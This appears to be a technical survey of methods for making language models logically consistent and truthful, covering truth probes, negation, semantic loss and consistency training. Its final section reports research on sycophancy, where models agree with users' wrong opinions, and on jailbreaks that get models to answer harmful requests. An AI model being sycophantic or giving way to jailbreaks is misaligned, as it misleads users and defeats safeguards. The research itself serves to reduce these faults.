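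The LoVer paper reports that, without L_inter, the verifier tends to accept every "true" copy and reject every "false" one. It then detects only the wording of the added sentence, which is the degenerate solution that CCS avoids by normalising the two groups of texts separately. The collapse seems to have been only partial, because a complete one would have made LoVer (sum) equivalent to majority voting. Without L_inter, LoVer (sum) scored 49.96% on GSM8K and 38.15% on MMLU-Pro, while majority voting scored 43.82% and 41.07%.

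LoVer (max) also depends heavily on the layer. On GSM8K, it scored 50.41% with layer 20 of mistral-7b but between 32% and 39% with the four other layers tested, all below majority voting. A researcher without labels would have no direct way to know that layer 20 was best. LoVer (sum) varied by less than 1.5 points across the same layers.

Accuracy depended more on how the solutions were generated than on the verifier. By default, the model starts each solution with a different one of its most probable first tokens and then always takes the most probable next token. With ordinary random sampling, LoVer's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53.14% to 31.31%, and majority voting's fell from 43.82% to 27.07%.

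### When every sampled answer is wrong

Two different final answers to a maths problem cannot both be right, but the model may not have produced the right one at all. "Exactly one answer is correct" is therefore not a law of logic in the way that negation is.

In that case, an accurate verifier would reject all the answers. If it gave three answers readouts of 0.01 each, its L_inter would be 2.04, while a verifier that fully accepted one wrong answer would have a loss of zero. The other two parts of the loss do not prevent this, since a wrong answer can have consistent readouts across its copies and its group. The same network processes every question, so training on such questions may also make it more likely to accept wrong answers to other questions.

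Wang and colleagues defend the assumption with one statistic. They report that when a Qwen 2.5 model generates ten solutions per GSM8K question, at least one is correct for 91.43% of questions. This percentage cannot describe the samples behind the main qwen-7b results, because the labelled verifier scored 92.11% there, and a verifier that only chooses among samples cannot be right more often than the samples contain a right answer. The percentage is also identical to LoVer's own accuracy, which suggests a mix-up.

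The assumption probably fails more often on harder problems. On iGSM problems with up to 2 operations, LoVer improved mistral-7b's accuracy over majority voting from 55% to 67%. With up to 16 operations, it improved accuracy from 18% to 21%, or three problems out of 100. Even the labelled verifier reached only 44.5% over all difficulty levels, and many of the remaining problems may have had no correct solution to choose. A weaker constraint, that at most one answer is correct, would let the verifier reject every answer in such cases, but the verifier could then satisfy it by rejecting every answer to every question.

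### Do probes follow "not", "and" and "or"?

All these constraints assume that a model's hidden representations reflect the logical form of a sentence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested this assumption with probes trained on labelled data, so the difficulties of unsupervised training did not affect the result.

The first test, on six topics, trained probes on affirmative statements and applied them to negated statements about the same facts. As a control, probes trained on a Llama model with random weights performed at or close to chance. The table shows on how many topics the probes ranked true negated statements above false ones more often than not.

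| Model | Topics passed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

More capable models did better, and from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards the type of probe hardly mattered. The researchers conclude that failures come from the model, not the probe.

The choice of layer may be part of the explanation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" misclassified almost all the negated ones. It gave high scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", as if "not" were absent. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified negated statements well.

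Poulis and colleagues explain this change with two directions. True and false sentences switch places along the first direction when they contain "not", but not along the second. At layer 7, the first accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the second for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the second accounted for more. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* used layers 12 and 13 for its two 8B models, so it may have measured them during this transition.

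A negation penalty can detect the early-layer fault because both Paris sentences get high readouts. But at a layer where the model has not yet combined "not" with the rest of the sentence, the penalty cannot add the missing information to a frozen representation.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested four types of probe on conjunctions and disjunctions in Llama-3.1-8B. All four passed on every topic, although disjunctions were harder on three topics. These results support the sign test less than they seem to, because a probe could pass while ignoring the words "and" and "or". Suppose it gave each compound the average score of its parts: 1 if both are true, 0.5 if one is, and 0 if neither is. It would rank every true conjunction above every false one, and every true disjunction above every false one. The sign test uses pairs with one true part. This probe would score both the conjunction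 and the disjunction of such a pair 0.5, so it could not determine the sign.

More complicated compound statements are likely to be harder. Poulis and colleagues found that truth could be read only from later layers when the model had to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Truth directions also became less reliable as the number of reasoning steps grew. A constraint that links many statements may therefore fail because the model has not computed whether the compound statement is true.

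### Responses to premises

Logical relations also hold between sentences in the same text. If a premise supports a hypothesis, placing the premise before the hypothesis should raise the probe's readout for the hypothesis. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 and OLMo models in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using probes trained with and without labels.

One dataset, SNLI, describes pictures that the model is not shown. A typical premise is "Four children are playing in some water", with the hypothesis "The children are wet". The prompt described the premise as either correct or incorrect. The other dataset, EntailmentBank, uses school science questions. The table gives the average readouts of logistic regression probes, at their most accurate layers in Llama2-7b, for hypotheses that follow from their premises.

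| Dataset | Premises in the probe's training texts? | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect | No premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | No | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| EntailmentBank | Yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| SNLI | No | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| SNLI | Yes | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Supporting premises raised the readouts in every case, so the probes responded to context. But a premise described as incorrect also raised them. Calling "Four children are playing in some water" an incorrect description gives a reader no additional reason to think that the children are wet, yet it raised the readout of the SNLI probe trained with premises from 0.51 to 0.81.

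Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that a model might rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true and ignore what the prompt asserts about it. That could explain the EntailmentBank result, where the premises are general facts. It is a poor explanation for the SNLI result, because SNLI premises describe pictures that the model has no independent information about.

The researchers also replaced premises with random characters or unrelated sentences, and divided the resulting change in the readout by the change that the real premise caused. Ideally, this ratio would be 0. For the probes trained without premises, it was between 0.90 and 1.11, so irrelevant text typically moved the readout about as far as the real premise did. Training with premises reduced the ratio to between 0.52 and 0.72. The researchers used these measures only for evaluation, not for training, but they show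 how much noise a loss built on premises would have to overcome.

In a further experiment, the researchers shifted Llama2-13b's vectors for affirmed premises towards "false" along each probe's direction. Readouts for entailed hypotheses fell by up to about ten percentage points, while readouts for contradicted ones rose. The direction therefore seems to play some part in the model's inferences, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train representations as well as read them.

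### What a negation loss presupposes

A negation loss assumes that the model represents the negated text as the opposite of the original. Yoon, Lim and colleagues reported in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026) that current models often fail to act on a negation. They inserted "not" or a similar expression into questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%. These are odd questions, and a model might treat "not" as a mistake, but models repeated their original answers more often when they were more confident in them.

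Yoon and colleagues traced the cause mainly in Gemma 3-12B. Negation weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer, strengthens others that promote the general category (such as cities), and activates neurons that favour particular members of it (such as Paris). When the model handled the negation correctly, one head's attention to the words that identify the answer dropped from 36.3% to 8.6%. When it failed, the same head's attention started at 38.1% and was still 17.2% after the negation. In this account, negation suppresses the original answer by degrees, and the suppression can be too weak to overcome a strongly supported answer.

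If truth readouts behave like these answers, the negation penalty would be largest where the model is most confident, and it would push the correct readout down as strongly as the incorrect one.

Other evidence suggests that a model often contains the relevant information even when its answer is wrong. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right completion for only 45% to 58% of negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of affirmative ones. But adding the negation moved their preference toward the right completion at least 95% of the time. Disabling attention in the later layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%, so shortcuts in those layers explain some of the errors but not all.

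Zhou and colleagues found that the two models they examined in detail suppress the negated concept, but more often build a representation of the whole phrase, such as one close to "solid" or "liquid" for "not gas". This differs in emphasis from the account of Yoon and colleagues, who used different prompts and mostly different models. The gap Laubrock found between probes and answers was extreme in the Apertus base model, whose answers tended to rank false negated statements above true ones.

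A probe on a frozen model can benefit from this gap by reading a middle layer, before the shortcuts take effect. CCS and LoVer also avoid the word "not" by ending their texts in "Yes" and "No", or "true" and "false". But the model must still connect that ending to the claim before it, and the SNLI probes handled "is incorrect" badly.

Yoon and colleagues also trained Gemma 3-12B to handle negation better, using a loss on its outputs. The loss enlarges the change that negation already makes to the output scores until another answer beats the original by a set margin, which is larger when the model was more confident in its original answer. A second term keeps the answers to questions without negation close to what they were. The share of answers that changed when the question was negated rose from 58% to 97% on the training benchmark's test questions and from 47% to 85% on five other benchmarks.

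Simpler training methods changed answers about as often but had other drawbacks. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, changed every answer on the training benchmark's test questions, but only 43% of the new answers were in the right category. Ordinary fine-tuning kept answers in the right category, but the model mostly learned to give the same few substitutes. Both methods made the original answer rare under negation without teaching the model to work out what the negation excludes.

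## How can facts enter the loss?

Many sets of beliefs can satisfy the same logical constraints, so a loss needs outside information to favour the true one. The simplest source is a list of statements labelled true or false. Facts can also come from a retrieved document or from a knowledge base, which can also supply rules.

### Labelled statements

The usual factual term is the cross-entropy between a probe's readouts and the truth labels, averaged over the labelled statements. Unlike the loss of contrast-consistent search, this term determines which end of the probe's direction means "true".

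Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier of this kind, a small network with three hidden layers, on the last token's hidden representation. They trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on statements about a sixth. It labelled 71% to 83% of test statements correctly, depending on the language model. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got nearly the same results.

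Most of the statements came from fixed templates filled in from tables of facts. For example, "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" is true, and replacing the 1 with a randomly chosen number, such as 34, makes it false. In the repeat experiment, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2-7b and 71.1% at the best layer of OPT-6.7b. Asking the models themselves gave an accuracy of only 54% to 56%.

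### From templates to a model's own text

Random replacement produces some absurd falsehoods, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." A model would rarely write such a sentence, so a probe that rejects it may still miss the errors models make.

Servedio and colleagues therefore built two harder datasets. For the first, they kept the templates but chose false values that were plausible according to the model. For example, they gave tantalum the symbol Tm instead of the original dataset's Cs. They also left out facts that the model did not seem to have learned.

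The second dataset contained the models' own sentences. Each model answered each trivia question ten times, and GPT-4o mini labeled every answer true or false by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, reasoning that the model has some knowledge of these facts but tends to get them wrong.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for layer 16 of Llama 2-7b.

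| Training statements | Test statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original templates | Original templates, new topic | 82.8 |
| Original templates | Plausible falsehoods | 74.5 |
| Plausible falsehoods | Plausible falsehoods, new topic | 76.9 |
| The model's own answers | The model's own answers, new quiz source | 59.4 |

Accuracy on the model's own answers was only about 9 points above chance, and it was lower at the other layers. Adjusting the threshold between "true" and "false" hardly helped. Probes trained on the original templates also did poorly on these answers. The main problem can't be a mismatch between training and test text, because the probe in the last row was trained and tested on the same kind of text.

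The researchers' choice of questions probably explains part of the drop. A model that gives the right answer five times out of ten is close to the limit of its knowledge, and its activations may contain little information about which five were right. We therefore cannot infer from this result how well probes work on answers that a model knows well. Both models are also small and old, and Servedio and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might do better.

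Some labels also depend on convention. This dataset counts "Darth Vader's son is Luke Skywalker" as true, whereas Dies and colleagues initially put fictional statements in the "not true" class. Merging the two datasets would give the probe conflicting labels for the same kind of sentence.

### What labels leave undetermined

A probe trained on correct labels can still learn the wrong property. If a model is supposed to answer truthfully in every training example, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that such examples cannot determine which of the two a probe learns, and that testing on more such examples cannot reveal it. When the training set also included labelled examples in which the two differed, a probe on the model's final layer separated true from false perfectly. That training set was also larger, so the experiment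 does not isolate the effect of the added examples.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests a similar confusion in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It prompts the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a user would expect false statements and not true ones. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly with this prompt and on sycophantic lies, which match what users want to hear.

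High accuracy on similar statements can also hide a simpler fault. The early-layer probes in Poulis and colleagues' study were nearly perfect on new sentences without "not" but wrong about almost all negated sentences. The labelled facts used in a loss should therefore include negations and cases where the truth is not the expected answer, even if that means fewer facts.

### Writing a label as a rule

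In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li and colleagues treat a label as one more logical rule and replace each logical operation with arithmetic on probabilities. They use the product t-norm, in which "A and B" becomes a·b and "A implies B" becomes min(1, b/a), where a and b are the probabilities of A and B.

A label becomes the rule "true implies Y", where Y is the labelled answer. Since "true" has the value 1, the rule has the value min(1, y/1) = y, which is the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer. A dataset is the conjunction of all its labels, so its value is the product of these probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

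−ln(y₁ · y₂ · … · y_N) = −ln y₁ − ln y₂ − … − ln y_N

This loss is cross-entropy, and the same steps convert other rules into losses. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so a model should give the same probability of contradiction in either order. The corresponding loss is |ln c₁ − ln c₂|, where c₁ and c₂ are the model's probabilities for the two orders. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.69, and computing it doesn't require knowing whether the sentences actually contradict each other. The researchers add these losses to the cross-entropy, each with its own weight.

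They also found that more labels did not make a model much more consistent. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. With 5% of the available labels, 62.4% of its contradiction judgements conflicted with its judgement of the same pair in reverse order. With all the labels, the figure was still 59.6%. Violations of rules connecting three sentences stayed at 14.8%. A model trained with 1% of the labels, and with the rule losses on unlabelled sentences, was much more consistent than an ordinary model trained with all the labels.

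One drawback of the recipe is that logically equivalent versions of a rule can produce different losses. For example, "A implies B" is logically the same as "not A, or B", but with a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the recipe gives the first version a value of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and the second a value of 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46.

### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, avoid this problem. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds. To find that probability, list every combination of truth values, compute the probability of each, and add up those that the rule allows:

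L_sem = −ln Σ (over allowed combinations) Π (over true statements) pᵢ · Π (over false statements) (1 − pᵢ)

For the rule "A implies B", with p(A) = 0.9 and p(B) = 0.4, the combinations are:

| A | B | Probability | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | Yes |
| True | False | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | No |
| False | True | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | Yes |
| False | False | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | Yes |

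The rule holds with probability 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, so the loss is −ln 0.46 ≈ 0.78.

Two equivalent formulas allow the same combinations, so they have the same loss. Making a rule stricter never lowers the loss. If the rule is just "A is true", the loss is −ln p(A), so labels are again a special case. Xu and colleagues prove that this is the only loss that meets a short list of such requirements, apart from a constant factor.

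The formula also applies to the rule that exactly one of several answers is correct, for which Wang and colleagues needed a squared term and an entropy term. Three readouts of ⅓ have a semantic loss of 0.81, and readouts of 1, 0 and 0 have a loss of zero. But neither this loss nor Wang and colleagues' depends on which answer is correct.

### How a fact blocks the easy way out

A model can satisfy the rule "A implies B" by assigning A a low probability, even when A is true. Suppose A is "An ostrich is a bird" and B is "An ostrich is an animal". If p(A) falls from 0.9 to 0.01 while p(B) stays at 0.4, the rule holds with probability 0.994 and the loss almost disappears.

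If A is labelled as true, the loss can include that fact in two ways, both of which penalise a low p(A). One is to add the cross-entropy −ln p(A) to the loss for the rule "A implies B". The other is to compute the semantic loss of a single constraint, "A is true, and A implies B". This constraint holds only when A and B are both true, so its semantic loss is −ln(p(A)·p(B)).

| p(A) | p(B) | Rule only | Rule plus separate label | Single constraint |
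|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 5.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Both versions make the second row much worse than the first, and both favour the third row, where the model accepts A and B. But their slopes differ in the first row, where training starts. The rule alone gives the loss a slope of 1.30 with respect to p(A) and −1.96 with respect to p(B), so training on it lowers p(A) and raises p(B). The separate label adds −1.11 to the slope for p(A), which leaves it slightly positive, so the first steps would lower p(A) even though A is labelled true. This reverses once p(B) has risen a little. With the single constraint, the slopes are −1.11 and −2.50, so training raises both p(A) and p(B) from the start.

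However, the single constraint is just cross-entropy with a "true" label on each statement. The rule was used only to derive the label for B from the label for A.

Xu and colleagues trained image classifiers with ordinary labels plus a semantic loss for the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. Their results, shown in the table as accuracy in per cent, suggest when a rule is most useful.

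| Dataset | Labelled images | Labels only | Labels and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 78.5 | 98.4 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | All | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Clothing (FASHION) | 100 | 69.5 | 86.7 |
| Clothing (FASHION) | All | 89.9 | 89.8 |

The rule helped a lot when there were few labels and made almost no difference when there were many.

### The independence assumption

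The formula multiplies probabilities as if the statements were independent, which is an odd assumption for a loss about logically connected statements.

Suppose "The bar is iron" and "The bar is a metal" each have a readout of 0.5. These readouts are consistent with the laws of probability, so their squared implication penalty is zero. Semantic loss treats the two statements as independent, so it assigns a probability of 0.25 to the impossible case that the bar is iron but not a metal. The loss is therefore −ln 0.75 ≈ 0.29. Training would lower the readout for "iron" and raise the one for "metal", even without any new information about the bar.

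Semantic loss pushes readouts towards certainty, as the confidence term does in contrast-consistent search. This is useful in image classification, where every picture has one correct class, but less suitable for questions on which the model should remain uncertain.

### A language model trained on facts and rules

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) apply semantic loss to language models and call the resulting models LoCo-LMs. They ask the model a question such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and use the probability that its next token is an affirmative answer. They put these probabilities into the semantic loss for a rule and adjust the model's weights to reduce it. The loss is computed from output probabilities, but its gradient also reaches the layers that produce them.

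Their main source was BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and implications. They trained on 1,072 facts about seven entities, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer, and tested on 12,636 facts about 85 others. They applied BeliefBank's 2,224 general implications to the seven entities, which gave 14,005 specific rules.

The first experiment used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. Calanzone and colleagues compared semantic loss with cross-entropy on the facts alone and with ConCoRD, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a solver to revise conflicting answers. In the table, factuality is an F1 score, which falls when the model labels true statements false or false statements true. Consistency is how often the model labels a rule's conclusion true when it labels the premise true.

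| Training facts | Cross-entropy: factuality | Cross-entropy: consistency | LoCo: factuality | LoCo: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 796 facts that appear as premises | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| A random 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| A random 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| A random 75% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Before training, Macaw scored 0.81 for factuality and 0.83 for consistency, and ConCoRD scored 0.91 for both.

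The large lead for the rules in the first row is weak evidence that they help, because the cross-entropy model had collapsed into calling almost everything false. About 90% of the facts are false, and a loss that gave more weight to the true ones might have prevented this. The last row is a fairer comparison because it uses 75% of the facts, or about 800, which is nearly the same number as in the first row. When those facts included conclusions as well as premises, cross-entropy did as well as semantic loss without using any rules. It was already slightly ahead on factuality with 10% of the facts.

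Semantic loss had its clearest advantage with 5% of the facts, or about 54. Even then, the gain was in consistency, and factuality only matched the untrained model's score.

### One rule improves, another gets worse

A second experiment tested three kinds of constraint on Llama-2-7B. The first required a statement and its negation to have opposite truth values. The second combined implications with the known truth value of the premise, as the single constraint above did. The third combined the first two. The table gives scores on the test facts, averaged over several wordings of the question. The average in the fifth column covers six measures of factuality and consistency, three of which are not shown. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

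| Model | Factuality | Implication | Negation | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 52.3 |
| The same, reasoning step by step | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 52.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 44.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, cross-entropy | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 116.9 |
| LoCo, negation | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 62.2 |
| LoCo, implication with facts | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 67.2 |
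| LoCo, both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 62.2 |

The model trained on implications scores almost perfectly on facts and implications, yet it gives nearly every statement the same truth value as its negation. It seems to have learned the facts but not the effect of "not", which none of its constraints covered. Adding the negation constraint fixes most of this but lowers factuality from 0.98 to 0.75. Calanzone and colleagues recommend combining all the constraints when it is unclear which ones an application will need.

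The cross-entropy model did worse than the untrained one here, even though it had seen more facts than the LoCo models. Its perplexity more than doubled. Since cross-entropy worked well on Macaw with plenty of facts, this looks more like a failed training run than a limitation of cross-entropy. LoCo training with the combined constraint also raised perplexity, by 19%, although the paper concludes that LoCo training does not harm fluency.

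The combined constraint also raised the average score of the newer Llama-3.1-8B from 0.52 to 0.78. The model's reported perplexity is 78.22 before and after training, which is surprising because training changed its weights.

### Do the gains carry over to new statements?

The BeliefBank test covers entities that were left out of training, so it measures some generalisation. But the test set is mostly animals and a few plants, and many of them resemble the training entities. Calanzone and colleagues think this similarity makes the transfer possible.

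They also trained Llama-2-7B on 1,227 rules from ConceptNet, a large knowledge graph, about six broad classes such as dogs and boats. They tested the model on 432 narrower classes, which should inherit many of the same properties. Factuality rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and implication consistency from 0.41 to 0.80. Consistency with reversed implications, where a false conclusion means the premise is false, fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

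The hardest test used EntailmentBank, which links school science facts in chains of inference up to five steps long. A typical chain leads from "melting is a kind of phase change" and other premises to the conclusion that melting ice keeps its mass. The model trained on implications scored 0.98 at every length, while the untrained model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.63 as the chains grew longer.

This score is less impressive than it looks because it counts an error only when the model accepts the premises but not the conclusion. A model that always answers "yes" would therefore score perfectly. Calanzone and colleagues report that, with "yes" and "no" as the options, the implication model answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and "no" to none, and its other answers were invalid. Every statement in this test is true, so the test cannot distinguish knowledge from a tendency to answer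 "yes". The model trained on both constraints gave more varied answers and scored 0.68 to 0.69, which is better than the untrained model on long chains and worse on short ones.

### Using readouts in place of output probabilities

Semantic loss requires only a number between 0 and 1 for each statement, so a probe's readout p = σ(θ·h + b) can be used directly. In the example with readouts of 0.9 and 0.4, the gradient is 0.12·θ for the hidden representation of A and −0.47·θ for that of B. A training step would move B's representation along the truth direction θ and A's representation a shorter distance the opposite way.

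The result is meaningful only if the readouts behave like probabilities that the statements in the rules are true. A probe can rank statements fairly well without meeting this requirement. Azaria and Mitchell also tested their probe on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b and labelled by three human judges. When Servedio and colleagues repeated this test with a probe on the last layer, its accuracy was 64% with a threshold of 0.5 and 73% with a tuned threshold, which averaged 0.89. So a readout of 0.8 on these sentences suggested that the sentence was false, but a semantic loss would have counted it as strong evidence of truth.

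The probe would also have to handle every kind of sentence in the rules, including negations, at the layer where the researcher applies the loss. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested a similar combination of logic and labels on a frozen model, though with negation as the only logical relation.

No published work appears to train a whole language model with a semantic loss computed from a truth probe's readouts. The closest case that Calanzone and colleagues mention is a 2023 paper by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, who applied a semantic loss to the internal vectors for entities in an encoder, a model that processes text but does not generate it. The task was to reason about family relationships in short artificial stories. The vectors represented individual characters, whereas a truth probe needs a vector for a whole statement.

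### What facts cost

Human labels are probably the most reliable source for a loss, but they are slow to produce. Three judges checked the OPT sentences, and only 245 remained in the final set. Templates produce thousands of labelled statements with little effort, but probes trained on them did poorly on the models' own answers. A language model can label free text at scale if it has reference answers, as GPT-4o mini did, though Servedio and colleagues say that more checking by people would help. Labels from the model's own majority vote take the least effort, but they don't add facts from outside the model.

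Wrong labels do the most damage when the model was already confident in the right answer, because a large gap between readout and label produces a large training step.

A knowledge base can supply many rules for each training fact. BeliefBank's general implications produced about 13 specific rules for each one. Computing a semantic loss can take exponential time, but for BeliefBank it took about 2.5 milliseconds per rule because software first converted each rule into a compact form. Training also adds no computation when the model is later used, whereas ConCoRD must run its solver on every set of answers. On the same test, ConCoRD took 3,669 seconds and the LoCo model took 2,405.

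The rules are the weak point, because everyday generalisations have exceptions. Calanzone and colleagues give the example that "An albatross is a bird" implies "An albatross can fly", and hope that the model will infer that a cockerel can fly too. The same inference would be wrong for a penguin, which is also among the test entities. One of their ConceptNet rules infers from a dog being a mammal that it can be the mother of a puppy, which is false for male dogs. They warn that training on incorrect rules can damage consistency and fluency.

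Retrieved text is useful for subjects that no knowledge base covers. The loss would then depend on whether a document supports a claim, which is easier to check than whether the claim is true. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains a linear probe to detect this support from the hidden states of an "observer" model that reads another model's response. On a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance, the probes for four observers scored 0.879 to 0.894, and the probe for an observer with 3 billion parameters did nearly as well as the one for the largest. MiniCheck, a small model trained to judge support, scored 0.663.

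The probes scored lowest on summaries, between 0.770 and 0.838. They scored at least 0.858 on question answering, but ranking the responses by length alone gave 0.712, so part of the probes' score may come from length.

If a factual term is based on retrieved text and the text is wrong, the loss would penalise a model for correctly contradicting it. In the observer design, the readout comes from the observer's activations, so its gradient reaches the observer's weights and not those of the model that wrote the response. To train that model, a researcher would have to use the readout as a reward.

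## What happens when the loss changes the model's own activations?

Activation consistency training (ACT) changes a language model's weights so that an irrelevant cue in a prompt has less effect on its hidden representations. It needs no probe and no truth labels. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to reduce sycophancy and jailbreaks. In sycophancy, a model agrees with a user's opinion even when the opinion is wrong, and in a jailbreak, extra text gets a model to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse.

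### Clean and wrapped prompts

Each training example is a pair of prompts. The clean prompt might be "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4", and the wrapped prompt might be the same question with "I like answer A, but what do you think?" in front of it. If the model answers the clean prompt correctly, its activations on that prompt are an example of how it should process the wrapped one.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether the activations affect sycophancy by using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on the clean prompt and wrote them over its activations on the wrapped prompt, stopping when the model began its answer. Patching all layers raised the share of questions on which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%, while patching only layer 20 raised it to 65%. The researchers attribute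 the 14% of failures that remained with all layers patched to factual errors or to the user's opinion still influencing the answer.

ACT trains the model to produce the patched state by itself. Its loss is

L_ACT = average over layers and shared tokens of ‖h_θ(wrapped) − sg[h_θ₀(clean)]‖²

Here θ stands for the weights during training, θ₀ for the weights before training, and sg for a stop-gradient.

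The shared tokens are the longest run of tokens that ends both prompts. In the example, these are the tokens of the question and its options. The user's opinion comes before them in the wrapped prompt, so it can affect their vectors there. Irpan and colleagues first tried to match all token positions, but the model's behaviour diverged. Matching only the shared tokens made training more stable, but when a jailbreak adds text at the end of a prompt, there may be only one shared token, the end-of-sequence token. ACT still reduced the success of such jailbreaks.

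The loss has a weight of 0.0001, which worked well across model sizes. The squared distance between two vectors adds up the squared differences between their numbers, so it can be large. If two vectors of 2,880 numbers differed by 1 in each, the squared distance would be 2,880 and the weighted loss would be 0.288. Irpan and colleagues also note that even small gradients from activations can change a model's behaviour a lot.

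### What a fixed target prevents

In a toy model, the state for a question is a single number. A positive state leads to the correct answer and a negative one to the answer the user suggests. If the clean prompt gives 2 and the wrapped prompt gives −2, the squared distance between them is 16.

If training could move both states, the slope would be 8 for the clean state and −8 for the wrapped one. They would move towards each other at the same speed and meet at 0, where the loss is zero and the model favors neither answer. The loss would also be zero if both states were −2, but the model would then answer even the clean prompt incorrectly. A third degenerate solution is to give every prompt the same vector, which removes all information about the question.

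With a fixed target, only the wrapped state changes, and the loss reaches zero only when that state is 2. Using the same vector for every prompt no longer brings the loss to zero. If a second question has a target of −2, the best single value for both is 0, which leaves an average loss of 4. Shrinking all the activations also fails for the same reason.

A stop-gradient alone protects the target less than taking it from the initial model does. If the model recomputed the target with its current weights after each step, no gradient would flow through the clean state, but the target could still drift because the same weights process both prompts. A target taken from the initial model does not depend on the weights being trained, so it cannot drift, and the stop-gradient becomes mathematically redundant.

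The loss evaluates the new weights only on wrapped prompts, so the fixed target does not guarantee that the trained model still processes clean prompts as it did before. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to ignore important information in a prompt.

### Training the answers instead

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same pairs but applies its loss to outputs. The initial model writes a response y to the clean prompt, and training makes that response more probable after the wrapped prompt. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss as

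L_BCT = −Σ log P_θ(y | wrapped prompt)

This is ordinary cross-entropy with a pseudo-label. The target is again fixed, because the model writes y before training starts.

Irpan and colleagues trained models with both methods on multiple-choice questions and tested them on MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided sycophancy when the user suggested a wrong answer, and its accuracy on the unmodified questions.

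| Model | Avoids sycophancy: untrained | ACT | BCT | Accuracy: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

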